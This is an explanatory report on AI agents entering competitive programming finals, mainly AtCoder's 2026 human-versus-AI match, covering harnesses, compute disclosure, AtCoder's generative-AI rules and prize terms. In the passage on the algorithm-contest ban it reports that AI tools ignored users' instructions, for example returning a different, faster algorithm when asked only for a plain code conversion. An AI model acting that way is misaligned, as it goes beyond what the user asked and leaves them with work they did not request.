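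The harness is harder to guess. On an algorithm problem, the agent can stop as soon as the judge accepts its program, but a heuristic problem has no such end point. For two days, the agent has to generate its own test inputs, score each new program on them, keep the best one and decide when to give up on an approach. One small harness could serve both divisions if the model made most of these decisions itself. OpenAI could also have written a separate harness for the longer match.

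### Whether people could intervene

In 2025, OpenAI's model ran for the full ten hours without human help. The same may have been true in 2026, but neither The Decoder nor AtCoder's contest pages report whether OpenAI's staff could give the agent hints, choose its submissions or restart it.

A hint could matter a lot in the Heuristic Division. If an engineer had seen on the second morning that the agent was polishing a mediocre method and told it to try something else, the agent's final score would have been partly due to the engineer. Choosing which programs to submit could matter there too, because only the last submission counts in the system test. That choice would have made almost no difference in the Algorithm Division, since the judge reports at once whether a program is correct and the penalty didn't affect the agent's rank.

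A rule that allowed restarts would need to specify what staff could change. Restarting the harness from its last saved state after a server failure only saves the agent time it would have lost, but restarting it with new instructions amounts to giving the agent a hint.

The Decoder mentions that the agent solved problem E shortly after Minaiev left the livestream. The timing is almost certainly a coincidence. None of the 12 finalists solved E in seven hours, so even a former world champion would have been very unlikely to solve it for the agent in the short time after going off air.

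### The judge's computer and the entrant's computers

AtCoder's judge only runs finished programs, so each entrant needs other hardware to develop them. A finalist works on a desktop or laptop, while the agent uses the data-center processors that run the model, plus whatever machines test its code.

Press reports on the 2025 match, including heise online's, stated that all entrants had identical hardware. This is true of the judge, which ran the model's program and Psyho's on the same processor with the same two-second limit.

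This is very hard to believe as a claim about the machines on which entrants worked out their programs. OpenAI did not publish the size of its 2025 model, but other contest models give a sense of scale. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the chipmaker Nvidia with 550 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Compressed to four bits each, they take up about 275 gigabytes, several times the memory of an ordinary desktop computer. The same researchers also trained a model with 30 billion parameters, which would fit on a good desktop but write code slowly there. An AI company playing a world championship in public had no reason to limit itself to a model that small.

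AtCoder's 2025 announcement contains no hardware terms and calls OpenAI's entry only a "cutting-edge AI". Unless AtCoder confirms something stricter, the sensible reading is that OpenAI's and the finalists' programs ran on the same judge. AtCoder might also have given OpenAI the same kind of contest computer as the finalists and required it to test its programs there, while the model ran elsewhere. That would have limited OpenAI, because testing programs for a heuristic contest is slow on a single computer.

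The 2026 contest pages don't repeat the claim, and it should not be carried over to that year's match.

### OpenAI at the 2025 ICPC World Finals

Two months after losing to Psyho, OpenAI entered the ICPC World Finals for university teams and disclosed more about its setup. Its system solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that the system got the same problem PDF as the students, had the same five hours and submitted its programs to an official ICPC judge.

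OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad wrote that GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental model both generated solutions, and that the experimental model selected which ones to submit, with "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Ten days later, Willison added that OpenAI's Ahmed El-Kishky had confirmed that the models had no internet access but did have a sandbox, a closed-off environment where they could compile and test their code.

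The AtCoder agent did have a harness, so OpenAI's approach had changed by July 2026. The reason may be that AtCoder's problems were harder. At the ICPC, the system's first submission was correct for 11 of the 12 problems, so a harness could have helped little. At AtCoder, the agent failed repeatedly on two of the five problems.

Accounts of the ICPC run also differ on the hardest problem. Rohaninejad said that it took nine submissions, while Crouse (2025), in *How OpenAI Trained for Its Big Coding Victory*, reports from an interview with El-Kishky that the experimental model solved it on its second attempt. Both can be true if most of the failed submissions came from GPT-5, or if one attempt could include several submissions. Crouse also reports that a small OpenAI team traveled to the finals in Azerbaijan and had spent long nights on a dry run the week before. People clearly set up and looked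 after the system, but the model could still have chosen every submission. None of these accounts includes a figure for compute or cost.

### Sakana AI at Heuristic Contest 058

Sakana AI disclosed far more about resources after its agent, ALE-Agent, won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 in December 2025. During the four-hour contest, the agent called OpenAI's GPT-5.2 2,654 times and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview 2,119 times, or about 20 calls a minute. It wrote several programs at once, summarized what it had learned from their results and used the summaries to write the next ones. The agent cost $1,300 to run, including about $1,000 in fees for these calls. The rest went to infrastructure such as cloud servers.

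The agent made no submissions in the first two hours, then went straight to first place. Its closest rival was yosupo, who later played in the 2026 final. Sakana AI says it took part by special permission and has published the agent's logs, so outsiders can see what it tried and in what order.

At the same hourly rate, 24 hours of work would cost about $7,800. But OpenAI might have spent less than that on the two-day final, or a hundred times more, and we can't determine which from the result alone.

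### Nvidia at the 2026 Olympiad problems

The most detailed disclosure concerns the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), held about a month after the AtCoder match. The IOI is the world championship for school students, who have five hours to solve three problems on each of two days. Ficek and colleagues ran an Nvidia system on the problems during the contest. It scored 535.4 of 600 points, ahead of the best student's 498.27.

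The system followed the same limits as the students. It had no internet access and could make at most 50 submissions per problem and at most one a minute. Like them, it could run code locally. But it was not an official contestant, and the IOI did not supervise the run.

Its harness chose 50 submissions for each problem from 1,800 programs that the model wrote over five rounds. In each of the first four rounds, the model wrote 200 programs. The harness grouped similar ones together and submitted one from each of ten groups, to avoid wasting submissions on near copies. Before writing the next 200, the model received the judge's partial scores and three of the earlier programs. In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs. The harness ran those that compiled on 100 test inputs, made by generators the model had also written, and submitted the ten that ranked highest.

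The model wrote 1,800 programs per problem, 36 for every one it submitted. In tests on the previous year's problems, it produced about 84,000 tokens per program. At that length, 1,800 programs would come to about 150 million tokens. The run had up to 760 Nvidia GB300 GPUs, which are processors used to run large AI models.

The table compares these disclosures with those for the AtCoder finals. "Not stated" means the information isn't in the coverage and contest pages discussed here.

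| AI entry | Model | Internet | Who chose submissions | Compute or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AtCoder Heuristic final 2025 | not named | not stated | the model, running without human help | not stated |
| OpenAI, ICPC 2025 | GPT-5 and an unnamed experimental model | none | the experimental model | not stated |
| Sakana AI, Heuristic Contest 058 | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview | not stated | the agent | 4,773 calls, about $1,300 |
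| Nvidia, IOI 2026 problems | Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | none | the harness | up to 760 GPUs |
| OpenAI, AtCoder Algorithm final 2026 | "comparable to GPT-5.6" | none | not stated | not stated |
| OpenAI, AtCoder Heuristic final 2026 | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |

The last row has the least information, even though that match was the longest of the six and so gave an entrant the most time to use compute.

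### The argument over equal compute

Critics can argue that such a match is unequal if one side may use as many computers as it can pay for, because an agent can then follow hundreds of trains of thought at once and a human finalist only one. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem for Heuristic Contest 058, made a similar point after ALE-Agent won. In comments that Sakana AI published, he said the agent's "overwhelming number of trial-and-error steps", combined with a model's reasoning, was an advantage humans do not have. He still thought humans reasoned more accurately.

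Contest organizers also care about computing resources when people compete. At the ICPC, a team of three students must share one computer. AtCoder has worried about AI making its regular contests pay-to-win.

There is also good evidence that more compute raises scores. On the 2025 Olympiad problems, where the gold medal threshold was 438.3 points, Nvidia's large model averaged 304 with one program per problem. It averaged 502 with the full harness, which let it write up to 1,000 programs and submit 50. Part of this gain comes from the 50 submissions and the judge's feedback, which students also get. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2026) reports that another harness's results also improved steadily as it was given more compute.

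The reply is that a contest tests what an entrant can deliver in a fixed number of hours. A delivery company that needs a better route by Friday cares about the route and the bill, not how many copies of a system worked on it. On this view, running many copies at once is an ability of AI systems, like remembering thousands of old problems.

Equal compute for a person and a machine is also hard to define. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while 760 GPUs draw roughly a megawatt, as much as 50,000 brains. A limit based on equal energy use would rule out any serious AI entry. The difference in cost can be much smaller. ALE-Agent cost about $325 an hour, which a company might pay an expert consultant. Limiting the agent to one copy of its model would make it more comparable to one person, but even a single copy writes code many times faster than a person types.

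A large amount of compute does not guarantee a win either. Before Heuristic Contest 058, ALE-Agent had entered several AtCoder contests without winning any, and its overall results would have ranked it 66th among active players. When Ficek and colleagues reran the 2026 Olympiad problems five times with a simpler version of their harness, the scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, and the lowest was just below the best student's. On the 2025 ICPC problems, their large model stopped improving after two rounds, at an average of 9.6 problems out of 12.

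The five-hour limit also constrained the agent. For the live run, Nvidia's researchers compressed their model so that it would generate output 3.7 times as fast, although this cut its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4 to 52.8 percent. They judged that, in five hours, more attempts by a weaker model would do better than fewer attempts by a stronger one.

The reply is a convincing defense of holding the match, because testing whether an AI system can beat these finalists in the same hours doesn't require a cap on compute. It is a much weaker defense of not publishing the amount of compute used. The delivery company in the example cares about the bill, and an agent that wins for $5,000 is a very different product from one that wins for $5 million. Ficek and colleagues, whose system beat every student, describe their result as a comparison under equal time and submission limits,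 not equal resources.

AtCoder could have dealt with most of this without capping anything by asking OpenAI to report afterwards how many tokens the agent used in each division. If the model was close to one that OpenAI sells, anyone could then have estimated the cost by multiplying the tokens by the public price, and OpenAI would not have had to reveal how many processors it owns or how its harness works.

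## What AI help the human finalists could use

AtCoder does not state on its contest pages for the 2026 finals whether the human finalists could use AI. Its rules for regular contests that July banned generative AI (systems that produce new text or code, such as ChatGPT) almost completely in algorithm contests but allowed considerable use of it in heuristic contests. If the regular rules also applied in Tokyo, heuristic finalists could ask a chatbot for ideas and code but could not run an improvement loop, an automated cycle in which AI writes a program, runs it, reads the score and revises the code. AtCoder published no such limit for OpenAI's agent.

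### The ban in algorithm contests

The algorithm rules date from October 2025 and cover the Beginner, Regular and Grand Contests. The Beginner and Regular Contests already had a ban on AI help. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025) extended it to the Grand Contests, which are the qualifiers for the Algorithm final, soon after an AI solved a problem in one of them.

Contestants may use AI only to translate the problem. AtCoder (2025) supplies a fixed text that they must put before the problem when they give it to a chatbot. The text is an instruction to translate the problem without adding anything else, such as a summary or a strategy.

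A contestant may not ask AI about even a small part of the problem, or have it find a bug or explain why a program won't compile. Contestants also may not use AI to convert a program from Python to C++, because AtCoder had received reports of AI ignoring users' instructions. For example, someone who asked for a plain conversion of a slow program might get back a faster algorithm.

The human finalists must turn off code completion, in which a tool such as GitHub Copilot suggests the next lines as they type. AtCoder found it impractical to allow some suggestions and forbid others, since a tool can offer something much cleverer than the programmer had in mind. AtCoder also argues more generally that restricting AI better preserves "the joy of thinking through solutions". The October announcement does not mention money.

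Contestants can still search the web, as long as they avoid AI-written overviews and chat modes, and they can use mathematical software such as Mathematica. They can also use the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences. For example, a contestant who finds by brute force that the answers to the smallest cases of a problem are 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42 could look them up there and learn that they are Catalan numbers, which have a well-known formula.

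The rules also let contestants use code that AI wrote before the contest began. For example, a player could have a chatbot write and test a large library of standard algorithms during the week before a Grand Contest, then use that library in the contest.

### What the heuristic rules allowed

AtCoder's rules for heuristic contests were much looser. In the 16 June 2025 version, AtCoder welcomed AI as an aid to creativity and trial and error, and restricted only highly automated use with little human involvement (AtCoder, 2025).

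For the delivery-van problem, a contestant could ask a chatbot to suggest suitable methods, write a simulated annealing program from a description in plain English, and then fix the bugs. If the code came out wrong, the contestant could send the same prompt again by hand. But the rules banned writing a script that sent the prompt 100 times, scored the 100 programs and kept the best one.

A contestant was allowed to let a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code plan and carry out several steps in response to a single prompt. This broke the rules if the agent also ran test cases and generated or selected among several candidate programs.

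AtCoder drew the line there because it regarded its heuristic contests as competitions between humans and feared a "pay-to-win" structure in which money or computing power influenced the results. It cited recent research showing that generating and selecting many candidates was extremely powerful in short contests, where people have little time for trial and error. It did not name the research, but may have had in mind ALE-Bench, a test of AI systems based on heuristic contests, which it developed with Sakana AI.

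The ban was a precaution. AtCoder said in *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* (2025) that most past uses of AI in its heuristic contests would have been allowed under the new rules.

Contestants could use Optuna, which automatically tries out many values for a program's settings, such as how quickly simulated annealing stops accepting bad changes. AtCoder reasoned that a human had designed the strategy and the software was only exploring it. This distinction is sensible if the aim is to reward human ideas. It does less to limit the advantage of having more money, because a contestant with 100 processors can test far more settings than one with eight, and the AI rules set no limit on processors.

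### Which rules applied in Tokyo

For the Heuristic Division, the best evidence is AtCoder's statement that the June 2025 rules would apply to "all heuristic contests held from AHC049 onward", whether short or long. (AHC049 is a numbered contest in the regular AtCoder Heuristic Contest series.) Read literally, that includes the heuristic final of July 2026. But the announcement is about the AHC series, and AtCoder may not have had the finals in mind.

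The rules on AtCoder's page for the heuristic final end with "For other rules, see here." The wording doesn't identify those rules, which could be AtCoder's general contest rules, its AI rules or instructions written for the finals.

If the regular rules applied, the relevant version would have been the one that banned automatic improvement loops. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026), updated on 30 July 2026, three weeks after the match, still described that ban as part of the current rules. The stricter ban on AI in short contests only took effect in late August.

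AtCoder billed the event as "Human vs. AI", which is also a reason to doubt that the June 2025 rules applied. A finalist who had ChatGPT write most of the code would have made the comparison less clear, so the organizers could easily have banned chatbots in the room.

The table shows four possible rules for the heuristic finalists.

| Possible rule | What a finalist could do | Who the agent was playing |
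|---|---|---|
| June 2025 rules | get ideas and code from a chatbot, but not run a loop | people with AI assistants |
| No generative AI | write everything personally, perhaps with code completion | people working without AI |
| No limits on AI | run an agent of their own | people who could have used agents |
| No internet access | use only what was on the computer | mostly people working without AI |

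The June 2025 rules seem most likely, but a ban on AI would not be surprising. Unlimited AI use is the least likely, because AtCoder had spent the previous year trying to keep improvement loops out of its heuristic contests.

An internet ban would have limited finalists to AI models small enough to run on the contest computer, if the organizers allowed those, so most of the AI rules would have been irrelevant. It would also have disrupted the routine of montplusa, who told AtCoder that he listens to long singing streams on YouTube while solving problems.

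For the Algorithm Division, a ban on AI is more likely, although the October 2025 rules name only the three regular series, not the finals. AtCoder applied its Grand Contest rules when the public tried the problems of the 2025 Algorithm final in a parallel online contest. Those rules did not restrict AI at the time, but by July 2026 they would have banned it. The finalists in the room may not have played under these rules, but it would be odd to forbid AI in the qualifying contests and then allow it in the final.

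The results also suggest that the algorithm finalists had little or no help from AI. The Decoder reports that the agent solved problem C quickly and that no finalist solved it. If all 12 had been free to use strong AI models for seven hours, at least one would probably have solved it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because GPT-5.6 came out only that day and the finalists would not have had OpenAI's harness.

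### Computers and prepared code

AtCoder's contest pages also don't specify whether finalists worked on their own computers or whether they could bring code with them. In their profiles for AtCoder, three heuristic finalists describe how they normally prepare: saharan prepares files before a contest, montplusa prepares a folder, and bowwowforeach spends holidays maintaining libraries and tools.

In a heuristic contest, such files might contain a fast random number generator, a skeleton for simulated annealing and a script that tests a program on hundreds of inputs at once. A finalist who had to start on an empty computer might need an hour or two to rewrite them. That would be a serious loss in a four-hour contest but a small one over two days. It would matter even less in the Algorithm Division because there is less code to write.

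If finalists could bring their own files, they could also have brought AI-written code, unless a special rule forbade it. Their programs could then have included that code even if AI was banned during the contest. The effect was probably small in either division, because nobody can prepare the key idea for a problem they haven't seen.

### The advantage of an improvement loop

If the June 2025 rules applied to the heuristic finalists, both they and the agent could have used a language model, but only the agent could have used it in a loop. A finalist would have had to read each answer, run the program, look at the score and decide what to ask next.

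When Sakana AI's ALE-Agent won Heuristic Contest 058 in December 2025, it made about 20 model calls a minute. A person who prompted a chatbot once every three minutes would have made about a sixtieth as many. One well-chosen prompt from a top competitor may be as useful as many automatic ones, so the agent's advantage may be smaller than 60 to 1.

A loop can also find solutions that people don't expect. Hiroomi Nochide had expected his problem for that contest to be hard for language models because a good solution seemed to need insight from experiments. The problem asked for the best plan for building machines that produce apples, and machines that build those machines. ALE-Agent's winning program assigned value to some machines before they were operating, and made large changes to the production plan to escape mediocre solutions. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AtCoder's heuristic contests,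 said it had gone beyond the solution Nochide expected.

In that contest too, the June 2025 rules banned improvement loops for the human contestants, while ALE-Agent took part by special permission. Even so, yosupo was in a close race with it in the middle of the contest and finished second, without a loop if he followed the rules. An improvement loop is therefore a big advantage but doesn't guarantee an easy win, and the ban alone is unlikely to explain why OpenAI's agent won so clearly seven months later. That agent probably also had a better model and more compute, and it had two days instead of four hours.

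AtCoder probably could not have removed the asymmetry and still held the same match. Applying the June 2025 rules to OpenAI would have barred any agent that worked in a loop. Letting the finalists run loops would have allowed someone to hand the problem to an agent and watch, which would hardly count as a human entry. A middle option is for an expert to steer an agent and step in when it gets stuck, which is roughly how many professional programmers now work. A strong finalist with a good agent might have done better than either alone, but the match could not test that under the June 2025 rules.

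The ban was also getting harder to follow. AtCoder confirmed in 2026 that some ordinary chat services, given only a standard prompt, may write a program, test it and improve it on their own, so a contestant could break the rule without noticing. If the June 2025 rules applied in Tokyo and finalists could go online, some of them may have had access to this kind of automated improvement, though on a much smaller scale than OpenAI could run on its own computers.

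### What AtCoder changed afterwards

From 29 August 2026, AtCoder banned generative AI, in principle, in short heuristic contests. *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) explains that AI could by then do most of the work from the problem statement alone, including finding ideas and improving the program. Under the old rules, it had become harder to make sure that contestants' own reasoning affected their results. AtCoder was also concerned that expensive subscriptions gave some contestants better models, longer reasoning and more attempts.

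AtCoder doesn't mention the OpenAI match among its reasons. The match may have influenced the decision, but the June 2025 rules already included the concern about spending and the wish to keep human reasoning central. The new problem AtCoder described was the capability of AI services that any contestant could subscribe to.

The table compares the rules.

| Use of AI during a contest | Algorithm contests since October 2025 | Heuristic contests under the June 2025 rules | Short heuristic contests since 29 August 2026 |
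|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the problem | fixed prompt or translation tool | yes | with a fixed prompt |
| Asking for ideas | no | yes | no |
| Having a chatbot write or fix code | no | yes | no |
| Code completion | no | yes | approved tools only |
| Converting code to another language | no | yes | only tools supplied by the contest, with a fixed prompt |
| Running an improvement loop | no | no | no |

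AtCoder still allows code completion in short heuristic contests because their programs tend to be much longer than those in algorithm contests. In algorithm contests, it worries that a programmer could use a comment as a prompt, for example by typing "find the shortest path" and letting the tool write the code. It accepts this risk in heuristic contests for now because the approved tools answer immediately, without spending time reasoning about the problem.

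AI use is harder to regulate in long heuristic contests, which can last up to two weeks. AtCoder first planned to allow ordinary chat services even if those services ran tests, because users can't easily tell what a service does internally. It later dropped that plan and proposed two divisions, Human Only and With AI. AtCoder's survey *長期AHCの参加部門に関するアンケート* (2026), open until 17 August, explained that a complete ban could keep out people who routinely program with AI, since long contests often require a lot of code.

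The Human Only and With AI divisions would get the same problem and share one set of standings, with a mark showing each contestant's division, but they would have separate ratings. Contestants in the Human Only division could use AI for little more than code completion and translation. Those in the With AI division could use generally available services to find ideas and write code, but not special-purpose systems such as ALE-Agent or scripts that automate the whole cycle of writing, testing and improving programs. AtCoder had not yet decided whether to allow loops that a public chat service runs by itself.

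Splitting the short contests in the same way would have made their tasks difficult to write, because a task hard enough to challenge someone with AI could be too hard for someone without it. AtCoder found that on ordinary tasks, expensive AI plans already left contestants relatively little room for their own ideas.

AtCoder does not want to keep tightening the rules, because it expects writing large amounts of code without AI to become less and less common. Once AI is cheap enough, AtCoder may offer an official AI service with a fixed credit limit and ban all other AI services during contests. Contestants would then compete partly on how well they used the same small budget, and richer contestants could not buy more help.

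The survey also covers on-site contests, including future World Tour Finals. For these, AtCoder was considering either a human-only format or one that allows AI under much stricter limits than the online With AI division. Under either option, a finalist still could not run an automated system like ALE-Agent.

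## The Humanity Prevails Award

The Humanity Prevails Award offered finalists a chance to win an extra 600,000 yen ($4,000 at 150 yen to the dollar). AtCoder used the same wording for both divisions, offering the award to "the participant who defeats the AI and achieves first place". Nobody won it, because the AI agent came first in both.

### Who could win it

To receive the award, a finalist had to beat every other human as well as the agent. A finalist who beat the agent but lost to another human would have received nothing extra.

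Suppose Hana, Ken and the agent are the only entrants in a division. Hana beats Ken, and the ranking for the ordinary prizes includes only people.

| Order of finish | Hana receives | Ken receives |
|---|---|---|
| Hana, Ken, agent | 1,600,000 yen | 300,000 yen |
| Hana, agent, Ken | 1,600,000 yen | 300,000 yen |
| Agent, Hana, Ken | 1,000,000 yen | 300,000 yen |

Ken gets the same second prize whether or not he beats the agent. Only Hana can win the award, and she must beat the agent to do so.

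"First place" could mean first among the humans or first in a combined table that includes the agent, but this normally makes no difference. A human leads the combined table exactly when they are first among the humans and also ahead of the agent.

One exception could arise only if the heuristic final scored each answer relative to the best one anyone found. In the earlier example of two finalists and an agent under relative scoring, it arises if the agent does much worse on the first input, with a cost of 300 instead of 100. The agent then scores 1.33 and loses to both finalists. Finalist A leads the combined table by 1.45 to 1.41, but finalist B wins by 1.91 to 1.90 if AtCoder scores the humans without the agent. Both finalists have beaten the AI and have a claim to first place, so AtCoder would have had to decide which table counted.

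In the Heuristic Division, the award presumably depended on the final ranking after the system test, in which AtCoder ran the programs on new inputs. So a finalist who was ahead of the agent when submissions closed could still have lost the money.

The condition also limited the award's cost to 600,000 yen per division, barring ties, because only the winner could receive it. If AtCoder had promised that amount to every human who beat the agent, it could have owed up to 7,200,000 yen in a single division.

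Only one person can collect the award, so each finalist is less likely to win it than to beat the agent. Suppose the 12 finalists are equally strong and each has an independent 10 percent chance of beating the agent. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 percent, so each finalist's chance of winning the award is about 6 percent.

The 72 percent would be too high even if the 10 percent were right, because the finalists' chances aren't independent. A very good run by the agent lowers all of their chances at once. But the example still shows that an award can be likely to go to somebody even though each contestant is unlikely to win it.

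### What would have happened in a tie

AtCoder's contest pages have no rule for deciding the award in a tie. In the Algorithm Division, the time penalty would have broken most ties, so a human who matched the agent's score with a lower penalty would have finished ahead of it. It seems reasonable to count that as defeating the AI, even though both solved the same problems.

A true tie would also have required the same penalty. The human would then have shared first place with the agent but not defeated it in the ordinary sense, so under a strict reading of the condition that person would receive nothing extra.

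Two humans could also have tied for first place ahead of the agent. AtCoder might then have paid each of them the full 600,000 yen or split it equally between them. Its qualifying system averages the points for tied places. Averaging the ordinary first and second prizes in the same way would have given each of them 650,000 yen, but AtCoder may treat prize money differently from the points that decide who is invited to the finals.

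Ties were very unlikely in the Heuristic Division if its scores resembled those of 2025, when the top two scores had 13 digits each.

### The prize money

The ordinary prizes were the same in both divisions. AtCoder listed the award as "+600,000 JPY", added to the first prize of 1,000,000 yen, so a winner who also beat the agent would have received 1,600,000 yen.

AtCoder listed smaller prizes and no Humanity Prevails Award for the 2025 heuristic final, where Psyho beat OpenAI's model. The prizes were the same for that year's Algorithm final, which OpenAI did not enter.

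| Prize in each division | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 500,000 yen | 1,000,000 yen |
| Second | 200,000 yen | 300,000 yen |
| Third | 100,000 yen | 100,000 yen |
| Humanity Prevails Award | not listed | 600,000 yen |
| Total without the award | 800,000 yen | 1,400,000 yen |
| Total with the award | not applicable | 2,000,000 yen |

*AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic Announcement* (atcoder_official, 2025) called the 2025 match a special exhibition match and did not mention a bonus for beating the AI either.

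Psyho would have met the 2026 condition, since he finished ahead of the model and everyone else. He won the first prize of 500,000 yen, but the same result under the 2026 terms would have earned him 1,600,000 yen.

Each contest page announced the match and the award as part of its own contest, so there were probably two awards, worth 1,200,000 yen in total. The Decoder mentions a single award of 600,000 yen, but its article is mainly about the Algorithm Division. A single award for the whole event would also have needed a rule for humans winning both divisions, and AtCoder published none.

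No one could have won both awards, because no finalist played in both divisions. The most any one person could win was 1,600,000 yen. With both awards, the event's prize money could have reached 4,000,000 yen. Without them, it came to 2,800,000 yen, 75 percent more than in 2025.

### What the prizes encouraged

The 2026 prizes rewarded finalists slightly more for beating each other than for beating the agent. Finishing first rather than second among the humans was worth 700,000 yen, even if the agent beat both. Beating the agent was worth another 600,000 yen to the top human.

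This could have made the leading human cautious. Suppose that on the second day, a heuristic finalist leads the other humans but trails the agent, and is considering switching to a completely different method. The new method has a 10 percent chance of beating the agent and a 20 percent chance of losing the finalist's lead among the humans. On average, switching would gain 0.1 × 600,000 = 60,000 yen and lose 0.2 × 700,000 = 140,000 yen, so a finalist who cared only about money would keep the current method.

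The real risk might have been smaller. A finalist could keep the old program and resubmit it if the new method failed, losing only the time spent on the experiment. Being the person who beat OpenAI would presumably have been worth more than 600,000 yen to many finalists.

If two humans had both finished ahead of the agent, the winner would have received 1,600,000 yen and the runner-up 300,000. That difference of 1,300,000 yen would have been much larger than the 300,000 yen between first and second prize in 2025.

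### A separate ranking for people

The agent's first place probably did not cost the humans any prize money. AtCoder called the match an exhibition, which usually means the result doesn't count towards the official ranking. In 2025, the contest menu for the heuristic final listed "Standings(Exhibition)" separately from "Standings".

That final had two runners-up, one in each ranking. According to The Decoder, OpenAI described its model's second place as the first known top-three finish by an AI in a leading programming and math competition. The human runner-up, terry_u16, who was third if the model counted, described himself as "Runner-up at AWTF2025" in the finalist profile that AtCoder published the following year.

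If AtCoder paid the 2025 prizes by the human ranking, terry_u16 was due 200,000 yen. Under a combined ranking, he would have received 100,000 yen and the next human would have received nothing.

The Decoder's combined result for the 2026 Algorithm Division lists OpenAI first and tour1st second, but it does not establish who was due which prize. If AtCoder had awarded prizes by that ranking, OpenAI would have received the first prize of 1,000,000 yen and tour1st 300,000 yen. Across both divisions, OpenAI, a sponsor of the event, would have received 2,000,000 of the 2,800,000 yen in ordinary prizes.

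AtCoder doesn't state on its contest pages that only humans could win the ordinary prizes, but the wording of the award suggests it. If "first place" referred to a ranking that included the agent, the words "defeats the AI" would be redundant, because anyone who finished first would have beaten it. The words are needed only if a human could finish first and still lose to the agent. This is not proof, since organizers often include redundant wording, but it fits the practice in 2025.

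On this reading, tour1st was due the human first prize in the Algorithm Division for the best human score. The Decoder does not report whether the prize was paid.

It is less clear who won the human first prize in the Heuristic Division. The Decoder gives final scores only for the Algorithm Division, and AtCoder's finalist profiles list the players' hopes but not their results. The ordinary standings for the heuristic final would show the winner if AtCoder again excluded the agent from them.

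### The "humanity surrenders" awards

According to Understanding AI, the organizers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards at the award ceremony for its results in the two divisions. The name reverses that of the Humanity Prevails Award, which no human had won. The fact that OpenAI received two is also weak evidence that AtCoder had offered a separate Humanity Prevails Award in each division.

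The "humanity surrenders" awards do not appear in the prize tables AtCoder published for the contests. They may have been a joke, perhaps with a certificate or trophy, and there is no sign that they included money. It is also unclear when the organizers thought of them. The agent had won the Heuristic Division by Wednesday night, so the organizers had at least a day to prepare the first award, but they could not be sure they would need a second until the Algorithm Division was well under way on Thursday.

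AtCoder's contest pages don't give the origin of the name "Humanity Prevails Award". It resembles a remark Psyho made in 2025, but Understanding AI does not connect the two, so any link is a guess.
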